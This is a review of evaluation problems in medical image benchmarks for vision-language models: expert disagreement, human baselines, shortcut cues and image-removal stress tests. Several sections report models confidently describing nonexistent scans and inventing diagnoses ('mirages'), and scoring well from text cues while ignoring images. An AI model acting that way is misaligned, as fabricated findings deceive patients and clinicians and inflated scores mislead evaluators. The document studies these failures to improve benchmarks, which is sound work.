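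Breast biopsies show the same pattern. *Progress in Medicine* (2015) cites a study by Joann Elmore and colleagues in which agreement was 96% for invasive cancer and 48% for benign tissue with abnormal-looking cells. So "biopsy-confirmed" is strong evidence for an advanced tumor but much weaker evidence for an early or borderline one, where a model's help would often be most useful.

Experts can also disagree with a label because the label is wrong. The two radiologists in Rafferty and Rajan's study accepted only 49% and 50% of the labels on 120 CheXpert images. Software had labeled these images from their radiology reports. In 64 of the 70 cases that either radiologist disputed, the original report supported the radiologists, so the software had usually extracted the wrong label. The sample contained equal numbers of six labels, including unreliable ones such as lung cancer, so the error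 rate of the whole dataset may be lower.

### What a split does to the score

When a panel of radiologists votes three to two for "yes", a benchmark normally records "yes" as the correct answer and marks a model wrong for answering "no". Elangovan and colleagues show that if a typical radiologist sides with the majority with probability p, their expected accuracy against the majority's answers is also p. On images that split the panel three to two, p is about 0.6, so a radiologist would have roughly a 1 in 60,000 chance of matching the majority on at least 80 of 100 such images.

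Three radiologists who had no part in writing the answer key matched it, on average, 95% of the time when the five who wrote it had been unanimous, and 63% of the time when those five had split three to two. For enlarged hearts, an average of 81% of the five's votes went to the majority answer, and the three radiologists also scored 81%.

A model that learns to predict the majority answer could score higher than each radiologist who voted, because the majority answer is steadier than any one person's. Such a model would be useful, but its score would measure how well it predicts the vote, which could itself be wrong.

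Items that experts disagree on also hide real differences in skill. On the images where the five radiologists were unanimous about support devices, the three new readers scored 98% and a preview version of Gemini 3 scored 72%. On the images that split the panel three to two, the readers' lead shrank from 26 points to five, with scores of 67% and 62%. *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye et al., 2024) reports a similar result. When a panel of three was unanimous, dermatologists included the reference diagnosis in their top three 92% of the time, compared with 82% for the AI system. When the panel disagreed completely, the figures were 62% and 63%. A benchmark with many disputed items can therefore make a mediocre model appear to perform as well as an expert.

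### Panels, several references and spreads

The usual remedy is a consensus panel, which takes many readings. Haggenmüller and colleagues needed 6,336 separate readings to label 792 lesions. The final labels also don't show how close each vote was. In 72 cases no diagnosis had a majority, so the most experienced pathologist decided, and labeled 37 of them as invasive melanoma. This pathologist had also called a larger share of all the slides invasive than anyone else on the panel. Another tie-breaker might well have produced different labels, which is why Elangovan and colleagues treat a tie-breaker's label as one more opinion. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* points out that majority votes can also miss a difficult but critical finding, because the one reader who notices it is outvoted.

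For free-text questions, a benchmark can keep several reference answers. *MORQA* (Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) used questions about wounds, each with replies from three doctors. When doctors judged their colleagues' replies, they found 97.5% acceptable, so most of the variation was in wording and emphasis. Scoring against a single reference would have penalized good answers that differed from it. Using several references requires two or more extra doctors to write full replies to every question. It can also hide real disagreements. If one doctor tells the patient with the swollen tonsil to go to the hospital tonight and another says Monday is soon enough, a model can match either and get full marks.

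A third approach scores the model against the spread of expert answers. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) argues for this because two votes out of three mean something critically different from three out of three. If three of five radiologists see fluid around the lung, "yes" could earn 0.6 of a point and "no" 0.4. Better still, the model could output a probability of "yes", and the scorer could measure its distance from 0.6. This approach needs the same independent readings as a panel but no meeting or tie-breaker.

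The spread of answers from five readers gives only a rough estimate of how radiologists in general would answer. If 80% of all radiologists would say yes, a panel of five will split three to two in favor about one time in five. The spread also doesn't show why the readers differed. The two who said no may have looked at a poor copy of the image, or they may have been right and the other three wrong.

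For most benchmarks, the most worthwhile practice is probably to publish every reader's answer along with the majority key, and to report scores separately for unanimous and split items, as Elangovan and colleagues recommend. This takes almost no extra work once a panel has read the images.

Clearer, more complete questions can also reduce disagreement, though probably not by much. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, studied doctors' grades of chatbot answers to text questions. The doctors disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the question multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. But the missing information explained only about 3% of the variation. Most of the disagreement was specific to individual cases, and none of the study's measures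 explained it.

### Who counts as an expert

An "expert" may be anyone from a student to a subspecialist. The expert evaluation in *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) had two annotators, one of them a medical student. According to the paper, the task did not require a radiologist because the annotators were mostly comparing outputs with existing reports and captions.

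That defense is reasonable for text. *Performance and Agreement When Annotating Chest X-ray Text Reports* compared nine people's labels for 200 reports with those of experienced radiologists, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A medical student scored 0.71, the same as a novice radiologist. A radiologist with intermediate experience scored 0.77, and an experienced radiographer, whose job is to take the images, scored 0.57.

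The expertise needed to read a medical image depends on what is being identified. *Impact of Radiologist Experience on AI Annotation Quality in Chest Radiographs* reports that less experienced staff could outline simple structures satisfactorily, but experience helped with complex ones. Even a fully qualified doctor may lack the relevant expertise. *Inter-observer variability between general pathologists and a specialist in breast pathology* reports good agreement on some lesions and low agreement on others. A benchmark paper should therefore state each rater's training and what the rater did. *MORQA*'s raters, for example, ranged from practicing dermatologists to people hired through a freelance website.

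### Fair human baselines

Comparing a model with doctors is less informative when the doctors lack the information and tools they normally use. In practice, a radiologist can read the referral note, open earlier scans, adjust the contrast and ask a colleague. Many tests allow none of this. If a ReXVQA question depends on an earlier film that only the radiologist who wrote the original report saw, a resident taking the test has to guess, and a wrong guess counts as a human error.

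Pathologists face similar limits. In *Concordance and Reproducibility of Melanoma Staging*, they received one glass slide per case and had to assume that it represented the whole lesion. Extra tools may matter a good deal. At one hospital in Haggenmüller and colleagues' study, the local diagnosis differed from the panel's in only 5.7% of cases, compared with 17.5% to 19.3% at the five other hospitals large enough to compare. That hospital routinely used extra stains on suspicious lesions and required two people to confirm a melanoma. Its patients may also have been easier to diagnose, which could explain part of the difference.

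The choice of cases can distort a baseline even more. The radiologists' lead in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* came from a balanced set of 200 X-rays, which only two of the three radiologists read. In a second set of 80, the finding was present in every image, so "yes" was always correct. The model LLaVA-Med-7B scored 100% on this set, while all three radiologists read it and scored 81%, 59% and 74%. The researchers had also selected these images based on how four AI systems answered. The radiologist who scored 81% had previously rated location boxes on 31 of the images and did better on those (87%) than on the rest (78%), although with so few images the difference could be chance.

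Dolphin and Knowles (2026), in *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, designed a fairer comparison. For each of 78 cases, three dermatologists had each listed up to three possible diagnoses. Dolphin and Knowles combined two of the lists into a reference and graded the third dermatologist and each model against it, allowing both the same number of guesses. They repeated this until each dermatologist had been graded against the other two.

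The dermatologist's first choice matched the colleagues' top diagnosis 28.6% of the time, and Gemini 3 Flash's matched it 29.1% of the time. The dermatologist did better on a looser measure, with at least one guess appearing on either colleague's list in 74.4% of cases, compared with 68.4% for the model. The similar first-choice scores are weak evidence of equal skill, because the experts agreed so little that the test can barely distinguish a good reader from a poor one. Dolphin and Knowles could use only cases where they knew which dermatologist had given which diagnosis, and these tended to be harder. They excluded 240 cases on which the dermatologists had been more confident and where a gap between doctor and model would have been easier to see.

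## Whether a correct answer depends on the image

A model can score well on an image benchmark without using the images, even when the reference answers are right and the comparison with doctors is fair. For example, the patient's message alone was enough to answer the multiple-choice question about the sore throat.

An answer depends on the image if changing the image would change the answer. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) calls a model visually reliant if its prediction changes when researchers remove the image or replace it with something uninformative, such as a blank. In the simplest test, image removal, researchers ask the same questions without the images and measure how much accuracy remains.

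An answer can depend on the image and still be wrong, as when a model misreads the photograph and names the wrong tonsil. Comparing overall accuracy with and without images can also understate how many answers depend on them. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right with the images and 55 without them. If the images corrected 25 answers and spoiled 10, they changed at least 35 answers, although the score rose by only 15.

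An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. If the message and the photograph both point to a swollen tonsil, a model that weighs both will give the same answer without the photograph. The test therefore shows whether the model needed the image, but a model can use an image without needing it. The test works best over many questions. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, the chest X-ray study in which radiologists beat every system, used 2,548 questions to sort systems into those that use the image, those that ignore it and those whose behavior is unstable.

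### Descriptions of images that don't exist

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) studied what models do when a question refers to an image they were never given. They call a confident description of such an image a "mirage". Models are better known for adding a false detail to their description of a real image, whereas in a mirage the model invents the whole image, though its final answer may still be correct.

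The Phantom-0 test has 200 open questions, ten in each of 20 categories, ranging from chest X-rays to license plates. One question is, "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" The models received only the text and were not told that an image was missing. GPT-5 then checked each reply for any mention of the missing image or any sign of doubt. The mirage rate is the share of replies with neither.

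Every leading model the researchers tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, had an average mirage rate above 60%. When they added a routine instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models' rates rose to between 90% and 100%. The replies were specific. When asked to identify the tissue on a nonexistent slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Gemini 3 Pro reported a large stroke on the left side of a brain scan that didn't exist.

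These rates are probably somewhat too high, because a general answer that described no image would also count as a mirage. Companies have since released newer models. The same models reported more often that the image was missing when used through ordinary chat interfaces, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the message brought the mirages back.

Asadi and colleagues also examined the medical images that models invented. They told Gemini 3 Pro that an image was attached when none was, and asked it to describe the image and give a final diagnosis. They did this 200 times each for a skin mole, a heart tracing, a brain MRI, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide. "Normal" and replies without a diagnosis were among the most common responses, but diseases outnumbered them overall. Melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment came up often.

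A request for a "final diagnosis" encourages a model to name a disease, so part of this bias may come from the prompt. Other tests show a bias toward normal findings. In one of the Phantom-0 examples, GPT-5 wrote a full report on a nonexistent chest X-ray and called it normal. In *RadImageNet-VQA*, Butsanets, Corbière and colleagues (2026) asked models multiple-choice questions about CT and MRI images without providing the images, and found that many of the correct guesses came from choosing "no pathology seen". Either default is dangerous, because it can send a healthy person for urgent tests or reassure someone whose scan nobody has read.

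### How much accuracy survives

To measure how much benchmarks reward this behavior, Asadi and colleagues calculated a mirage score, which is a model's accuracy without images divided by its accuracy with them. They tested four models on six benchmarks, three of them medical. Without images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average.

The mirage score divides a model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them. On MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 five-option questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 answered 456 questions (43.8%) correctly without the images and 61.5% with them. Its mirage score is 43.8 / 61.5 = 0.71, which seems to mean that 71% of its performance did not depend on the images.

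But random guessing would score 20% on these questions, with or without images. To leave out what luck alone provides, we can subtract the chance rate c from both figures:

adjusted score = (accuracy without images − c) / (accuracy with images − c)

For GPT-5.1 this is (43.8 − 20) / (61.5 − 20) = 0.57. A little over half of its accuracy above chance survives, which is still a serious problem for a benchmark about microscope images. The same calculation for the other counts that Asadi and colleagues report gives these results:

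| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Adjusted for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| MedXpertQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| MedXpertQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
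| MedXpertQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 0.49 | 0.31 |

Of the three models, Gemini 3 Pro scored highest with images and lowest without them. Its results conflict with one of the paper's main claims, that every model's accuracy without images was larger than the gain from adding them. On MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them. These figures come from a later experiment in the paper, so they may reflect a separate run.

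Yes/no questions produce a high mirage score even when a model learns nothing from the text, because it can still get about 50% by guessing. Accuracy with images can't exceed 100%, so the model's mirage score can't fall much below 0.5. If it scores 70% with images, its mirage score is 50 / 70 = 0.71, the same as GPT-5.1's on MicroVQA, but its adjusted score is 0.

The version of VQA-RAD that Asadi and colleagues used has 430 yes/no questions. Their claim about what the images add was almost certain to hold on this benchmark, because a model can get 50% right by guessing, which leaves at most 50 points for the images to add. They also found that medical benchmarks were more vulnerable than general ones, and VQA-RAD's yes/no format probably accounts for some of that difference.

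### Guessing with and without a warning

Many benchmark builders check for questions that can be answered without the image. They usually tell a model that the image is missing and ask for its best guess, then remove the questions it gets right. Asadi and colleagues compared this method with removing the image without telling the model. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks when told the image was missing. On the general benchmark MMMU-Pro, it scored lower when told in 23 subject categories, higher in 5 and the same in 2, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

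Asadi and colleagues infer that a model answering as if the image were there uses patterns that it doesn't use when warned that the image is missing. This is plausible but unproven, since the warning could also have made the model more cautious or less thorough. Whatever the explanation, a benchmark that has passed the usual check may still contain many questions that a model can answer without the image.

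Some of the hidden patterns may be benchmark material that models memorized in training. Answering without images, Gemini 3 Pro scored higher when the prompt named the dataset than when it didn't, as we would expect if its training data had included the questions or similar ones.

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) suggest two kinds of mirage. The model may answer from the wording of the question alone, or it may form something like a false image internally and answer from that. To look for these inside two open models, they asked each question with and without its image. They labeled the answer mirage-like if the two answers agreed and used similar words. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict this label from the model's internal activations.

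When the probes used activations from the run with the image, they were right 57% to 75% of the time on matched pairs of questions, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy rose to between 71% and 97% when they used the difference between the two runs. This higher accuracy is less impressive because the researchers had defined the label by comparing the outputs of the same two runs.

Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize that there are two kinds of mirage-like answers, but the evidence is indirect. In VQA-RAD, 98% of these answers were to questions that GPT-5-mini labeled as impossible for a person to answer without the image, compared with about half in MedXpertQA. If the hypothesis is right, removing telltale wording from questions will prevent only the mirage-like answers that rely on it.

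### A text-only model that beat the radiologists

Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions from the public training set of ReXVQA, the chest X-ray benchmark whose questions GPT-4o wrote from radiology reports. They removed all the images. On the private test set, this model outscored every leading multimodal model and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones.

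The model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it can't have memorized the test. It must have learned regularities in the questions, which are common in a dataset that one language model wrote from routine reports. For instance, radiologists often note that there is no pneumothorax, so "pneumothorax" is a good guess when a question asks which finding is absent.

The result shows that a high ReXVQA score is possible without any ability to read X-rays, so MedGemma's 83% can't by itself show that MedGemma reads them well. MedGemma may still have earned its score from the images, and running it on the same questions without the images would help to settle the matter. We can learn little about radiologists from this result, because the readers in the published ReXVQA comparison were three residents, none of whom had practiced on 100,000 of GPT-4o's questions.

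### Shortcuts in the question, the options and the image

A shortcut is a cue that lets a model pick the right answer without using the skill the item is meant to test. Wang and colleagues, who built MedQA-MM, stress that the same cue can be a shortcut in one item and proper evidence in another. For example, a chest tube is a shortcut if the question is which disease the patient was treated for, but proper evidence if the question is whether the tube is in place.

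To find out how much each part of an item contributes, Wang and colleagues tested 13 configurations of open models on 7,706 questions from six medical datasets:

| What the model received | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image, question and options | 62.63% |
| Question and options | 53.96% |
| Image and options | 43.84% |
| Options only | 29.71% |
| Nothing (random guessing) | 22.13% |

Adding the image to the options raised accuracy by 14 points, but by only 9 when the model already had the question. The text and the image provide some of the same information, so neither figure alone is the image's true contribution. The gain also varied by model, and medical training evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will gain more from the image. In the same tests, the image raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from about 62% to 73%, but MedGemma 27B's only from 44% to 48%.

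Some shortcuts lie in the answer options. Wang and colleagues tested three of these by editing the options. Accuracy fell by 6.58 points when they edited overlong correct answers, and by 3.50 points over 101 items when they edited wrong options that words such as "never" or "only" had made implausible. In the third experiment, only the correct option had contained a phrase about location, direction or the like. Accuracy fell by 4.77 points, also over 101 items, when they removed that contrast.

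To check whether the longer wrong options had simply been more convincing, Wang and colleagues also shortened the correct option and left the wrong ones unchanged. Models that saw only the options then chose the correct one 6.79 points less often. On 21 items whose text had stayed the same, the rate changed by 0.27 points. Shortening an answer can also remove useful detail, but the two experiments together are hard to explain unless the models have some preference for long answers.

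Other shortcuts are in the image itself, such as an arrow pointing to the tumor or a printed label naming the disease. When the researchers erased such marks from 200 images, GPT-5.4's accuracy barely changed, while one Qwen model lost 3.75 points. The image-removal test can't detect these shortcuts, because a model that reads the label instead of the scan will also lose accuracy when the image is removed.

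Human examiners also write questions that can be solved without the picture. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (Pokrywka, Grzybowski and colleagues, 2026) includes an example from a Polish specialist exam for emergency doctors. The question shows a CT scan of a head injury and asks which of five statements about the condition is false. Four describe bleeding between the skull and the brain's outer covering, while the fifth describes bleeding from veins underneath that covering. Anyone who knows the two conditions can pick the odd one out without seeing the scan or even reading the question.

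### Removing the questions that don't need an image

One remedy is to delete the questions that models answer correctly without the image. In the B-Clean method, which Asadi and colleagues propose, all the models being compared first answer the whole benchmark without images. The researchers then remove every question that at least one model got right, and test the models with images on the rest.

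Asadi and colleagues applied B-Clean to GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. It left 240 of the 1,042 questions in MicroVQA and 514 of the 2,000 in MedXpertQA. Accuracy on MicroVQA fell from 61–69% to 15–23%. The models' ranking also changed on two of the three benchmarks, which they take as a sign that the original rankings were partly inflated. But both changes were swaps between second and third place, and the new gaps, about ten questions in one case and five in the other, could easily be due to chance.

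The larger problem is that B-Clean also removes good questions. Suppose a benchmark has five-option questions whose text gives no clue to the answer. A model guessing at random misses each question with probability 0.8. Three models guessing independently all miss it with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, so B-Clean would delete about 49% of the benchmark even though none of its questions is faulty. With yes/no questions it would delete 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%. Adding more models to the comparison increases the share deleted. That share is therefore a poor measure of how many questions were faulty, and Asadi and colleagues warn against using it to judge a benchmark's quality.

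Most of the deletions from MicroVQA seem to reflect luck or cues that helped one model and not another. If the three models' successes without images had been unrelated, about 219 questions would have survived, and 240 did. If any good reader could have answered a fixed group of questions without the images, the models would have succeeded on the same questions far more often. The models agreed more on MedXpertQA, where 514 questions survived, compared with about 354 if their successes had been unrelated.

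Selection also explains why GPT-5.1 could score 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, below the 20% chance rate. GPT-5.1 had answered every remaining question wrongly without the image. If it ignored the images and repeated its earlier answers, it would score 0%, so 20% is no longer the right baseline. On the 37 questions it got right, its answer changed when it received the image.

Errors in the answer key make the cleaned scores still harder to interpret, because good models tend to miss questions with wrong reference answers. If 5% of MicroVQA's original questions had wrong keys and nearly all of them survived the cleaning, they would make up about a fifth of the remaining 240. Asadi and colleagues recommend using B-Clean only to compare the models that took part in the cleaning. Given these problems, small score differences even between those models are weak evidence that one is better.

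Wang and colleagues' benchmark, MedQA-MM, shows the same effect. They selected 1,000 questions from 4,432 candidates by scoring them for difficulty and dependence on the image, and by removing or repairing shortcuts. Models scored 5.21% from the text alone and 12.33% from the options alone. Random guessing should score around 20%, since most of the source questions have five options.

A model that is guessing can score far below chance only if someone has selected questions it gets wrong. Suppose a model sees 1,000 five-option questions that can't be answered without the images, and it gets 200 right by luck when the images are withheld. The researchers discard those 200 and test it again on the other 800, still without the images. If it repeats its answers, it scores 0%. If it switches at random to another option on one question in five, it gets about a quarter of those right and scores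 about 5%. A new model that wasn't used to select the questions would score about 20% on the same 800.

The text-only score of 5.21% is low because the selection removed questions these models could answer from text, along with their lucky guesses. The remaining text may still contain clues, and Wang and colleagues fairly call the result "shortcut-mitigated, not shortcut-free". Comparing against this score also exaggerates the value of the images. With everything available, the models scored 26.59%, which is 21 points above their text-only score but only about 7 above random guessing.

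The models did slightly better with the image and options alone (28.47%) than when they also had the question text. GPT-5.6 Sol classified 32 of 300 sampled errors as cases where the text had steered the model away from decisive evidence in the image. Selection may also have contributed, because a search for questions that models get wrong from the text will find many with misleading text.

### Benchmarks designed to need the image

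Researchers can also write new questions that require the image, instead of filtering old ones. RadImageNet-VQA, by Butsanets and colleagues, takes this furthest. Its benchmark has 9,000 questions, built from templates, about 1,000 CT and MRI images. The questions contain no patient history. When a question asks about disease, the wrong options are other diseases of the same body part, so knowing that the scan shows a knee, for example, doesn't help eliminate any of them.

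The design works, since without images models fell to about 25% on the four-option questions, which is the chance rate, and to between 2% and 10% on open questions. By comparison, they scored between 11.5% and 33% without images on the open questions of VQA-RAD and SLAKE, another radiology set. Butsanets and colleagues go too far in concluding that their dataset is "free from linguistic shortcuts", because they tested existing models and didn't train a text-only model on their questions. Asadi and colleagues did train one on ReXVQA.

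Models perform much worse when the text contains no clues to the answer. Butsanets and colleagues tested several models without extra training. Even with the images, none of these scored above 31% on open questions about disease, and their best multiple-choice score was 47%. GPT-5 scored 27.5% on whether a scan showed anything abnormal. About 28% of the images are normal, so a model could do equally well by calling every scan normal.

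RadImageNet-VQA leaves out much of a radiologist's work. Each item has a single slice, one disease label and no patient history, so a model could do well on the benchmark and still be poor at combining a scan with a patient's history.

Keeping the story makes it much harder to ensure that a question needs its image. Dolatabadi and colleagues told the model that wrote their questions that the image must provide essential evidence and that the text alone must not be enough. The internist who confirmed the answers in their sample of 100 also judged every question answerable from the evidence shown. But when the researchers replaced the images with blanks, every model kept about three-quarters of its accuracy:

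| Model | Original image | Blank image |
|---|---|---|
| Dolatabadi and colleagues' own model | 78.5% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.0% | 54.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 67.7% | 50.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57.3% | 43.3% |
| OctoMed 7B | 51.2% | 38.6% |

Dolatabadi and colleagues write that models "occasionally recover the correct answer from textual cues". "Occasionally" is too weak a word for getting more than half the questions right, although some of them are yes/no questions, which raises the chance rate. The internist's approval doesn't contradict this result, because the review covered only whether the questions could be answered from the evidence shown, not whether they could be answered without the image. Without the image, the models' explanations worsened more than their answers. A score for the quality of the reasoning fell by 30% to 51%, mostly because the models could no longer describe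 the right findings or connect them to the case.

Pokrywka and colleagues sorted the 286 Polish exam questions by how much the image should matter, which allows a finer comparison. They judged the image unnecessary in 15 questions, useful together with the text in 131, and dominant in 140. They did not tell the models when an image was missing, for the reason Asadi and colleagues had found. Random guessing would score 20% in all three groups.

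| Model | Image not dominant: without | Image not dominant: with | Image dominant: without | Image dominant: with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.8% | 84.2% | 54.3% | 73.6% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 76.7% | 76.0% | 45.0% | 52.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5% | 74.0% | 36.4% | 47.1% |
| LLaVA-Bielik 11B | 44.5% | 47.9% | 29.3% | 28.6% |

GPT-5.6 Sol clearly uses the images. They raised its accuracy by 19 points on image-dominant questions, where the image should matter most, and by only 3 points on the others. LLaVA-Bielik, a small model adapted to Polish, gained nothing from the images on the image-dominant questions. But GPT-5.6 Sol answered more than half of those questions correctly without the image, so people's judgment of whether a question needs its image is a poor guide to whether a model needs it. Memorization could explain some of these correct answers, because the exam papers are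 available online after the exams. Pokrywka and colleagues found little sign of memorization in the models they checked, but they didn't check GPT-5.6 Sol.

On the questions with human results, GPT-5.6 Sol was the only model to beat the doctors who had taken the exams, scoring 77.8% against their average of 70.1%. Nobody has tested the doctors without the images, and nearly all studies in this field have the same gap. Experienced examinees can also spot an odd option or guess from a patient's history, so without a human score on the same incomplete questions, we don't know how much of the models' success is unusual.

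### When the text is legitimate evidence

The main objection to image-removal tests is that doctors rightly interpret images in light of the patient's age and symptoms and how common each disease is. Suppose the message from the patient with the sore throat makes a swollen tonsil 80% likely, and the photograph raises this to 98%. The best answer is the same with or without the photograph. Giving that answer both times is good reasoning, and deleting the question from a benchmark would remove a realistic case.

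This objection rules out treating every correct answer without an image as cheating, but it doesn't cover all the cues that models use. The frequency of a disease among real patients is medical knowledge that will still be useful in a clinic, unlike the length of the correct option or GPT-4o's habits as a question writer. Wang and colleagues tested the borderline cases by removing background details such as occupation, substance use or ethnicity from 302 questions where the answer didn't require them. Average accuracy hardly changed for three of the four model families and fell by 1.3 points for the fourth, so most models weren't relying heavily on these details.

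The test instructions also affect how the results should be interpreted. In the benchmark runs by Asadi and colleagues, the prompt for the multiple-choice medical questions included the instruction "You MUST select exactly one answer." A model that picked the likeliest option was following instructions, so those runs reveal more about the benchmarks than about the models' honesty. Phantom-0 is better evidence on honesty because its questions were open-ended and the models were free to say that they had received no image.

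Asadi and colleagues answer the objection by saying that a well-grounded model should decline and ask for the missing image. The model could still use the history without claiming to have seen a picture. For the patient with the sore throat, a good reply would say that her photograph failed to upload, that her symptoms suggest a swollen tonsil or an abscess, and that trouble opening the mouth needs attention tonight whatever the picture shows.

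Models sometimes flag a missing image and answer anyway. *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026) describes a test with 60 questions from the Italian state medical exam. When the researchers replaced the image with a blank, the model flagged it in 35 cases but declined to answer in only four to six. When they told the model that others agreed on a different answer, it changed its answer about as often with the blank (98% of the time) as with the real image (94%). A clinician therefore can't tell whether a model has received the scan by challenging its diagnosis.

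It seems possible to make models more likely to abstain when an image can't support an answer. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) addresses this through training that includes blank and mismatched images. Changing the prompt can also help. In *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026), researchers covered the main lesion in 200 skin images and asked MedGemma 4B for a diagnosis. It abstained in 12% of cases and usually named basal cell carcinoma in the rest. When they asked it to describe the lesion before deciding, it abstained in 72%.

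## How answers change when the input is altered

An answer is stable if it changes with the decisive evidence but not with irrelevant details. If a patient's photograph shows a swollen tonsil, a model should choose "swollen tonsil" whether that option is labeled A or D. If someone replaces the photograph with one of a mouth ulcer, the model's answer to "What does the photograph show?" should change to "mouth ulcer".

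A model should keep its answer when irrelevant details change and revise it when the relevant evidence changes. Either is easy to achieve without the other. A model that always answers "yes" is unaffected by irrelevant changes, and a model that answers at random often changes its answer when the evidence changes. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft Research, 2025) examined both behaviors, using six stress tests on models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced.

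### Questions without their images

The first test removed the images from 743 *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) questions and 1,141 *JAMA* questions. The second test used 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image, because the text is often little more than "What is the diagnosis?" Random guessing would get 20% of these right. Each cell gives accuracy with the image, then without it.

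| Model | NEJM, 743 questions | JAMA, 1,141 questions | NEJM, 175 that need the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% → 67.6% | 86.6% → 82.9% | 66.3% → 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% → 65.0% | 84.8% → 74.9% | 67.4% → 37.1% |
| o3 | 80.9% → 67.0% | 84.8% → 82.7% | 61.7% → 37.7% |
| o4-mini | 75.9% → 66.5% | 80.5% → 78.4% | 58.9% → 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% → 37.3% | 69.9% → 68.9% | 46.3% → 3.4% |

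With 175 questions, each score has a 95% margin of error of about 7 points. Four models scored 14 to 18 points above chance without the image, which is too large a gap to be luck. Gu and colleagues suggest that the models had memorized published questions or were naming common diseases. GPT-4o had the lowest score, 3.4%, because it usually refused to answer, which is arguably the best behavior in the table.

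*Diagnostic performance of large language models on the NEJM image challenge*, an independent study, conflicts with part of this. It reports that removing the images from 200 cases caused no significant drop for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude 4 Opus. A 15-point drop like the one in the table would normally be significant with 200 cases, so the choice of questions or the prompts probably contributed to the conflicting results.

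Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, replaced the images in 60 Italian medical exam questions with a blank placeholder and ran each model ten times. GPT-4o's score fell from 83.2% to 55.3%, while GPT-5-mini lost 8.5 points, Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 5.6 and Gemini 2.0 lost 2.4. Felizzi and colleagues credit GPT-4o with the strongest visual grounding, but they attribute its drop largely to refusals to answer. Those refusals show that the model noticed the missing image, which is weak evidence that it reads images well. With only 60 questions, the scores have margins of error of 7 to 11 points, too wide to rank the other three models.

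### Changing the answer options

For the third test, Gu and colleagues shuffled the answer options on the 175 questions. With the image, accuracy changed little. GPT-5's score rose from 66.3% to 70.9%, and o4-mini's fell from 58.9% to 55.4%. Without the image, GPT-5 gave 10 fewer correct answers, o3 gave 11 fewer and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 7 fewer. The paper describes drops "across all models", but its table shows no change for o4-mini.

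Some of these shifts may be noise. As with image removal, accuracy figures don't show how many individual answers changed, and that number is needed to rule out luck. If o3 lost 15 correct answers and gained 4 after the shuffle, chance would rarely produce a split that uneven. If it lost 35 and gained 24, the net loss would still be 11, but it could easily be luck. The model would also be much less stable than in the first case, because at least a third of its answers would have changed. *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026) uses a more direct measure on MedGemma by reversing the options and checking whether the model repeats the same disease or the same letter.

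In the fourth test, Gu and colleagues replaced one to four of the wrong options with options from other questions. Without the image, GPT-5's accuracy fell steadily from 37.7% to 20.0%, which is chance. So the original options must have been helping it, perhaps because it had memorized the published question or because question writers choose wrong answers that resemble the right one. With the image, its accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.9%. This rise isn't a sign of fragility, because doctors would also find a question about a rash easier if the other options were a broken wrist and a lung tumor.

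Another test replaced one wrong option with "Unknown", the sensible choice when there is no image. Without the image, GPT-5 rose from 37.7% to 42.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 37.1% to 45.7%, but o3 fell to 34.3%, again contrary to the paper's claim about all models. A random guesser that never chooses "Unknown" would go from one in five correct to one in four, so we'd expect a gain of about 5 points from a model that rules out "Unknown" as a wrong answer.

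### Swapping in another image

The fifth test comes closest to changing only the decisive evidence. Gu and colleagues took 40 questions with distinctive images and replaced each image with one showing a disease listed among the wrong options, which changed the correct answer but left the text the same. Accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7% for GPT-5, from 80.8% to 47.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 76.7% to 52.5% for o3 and from 71.7% to 37.5% for o4-mini. GPT-4o's accuracy rose slightly, from 36.7% to 41.7%.

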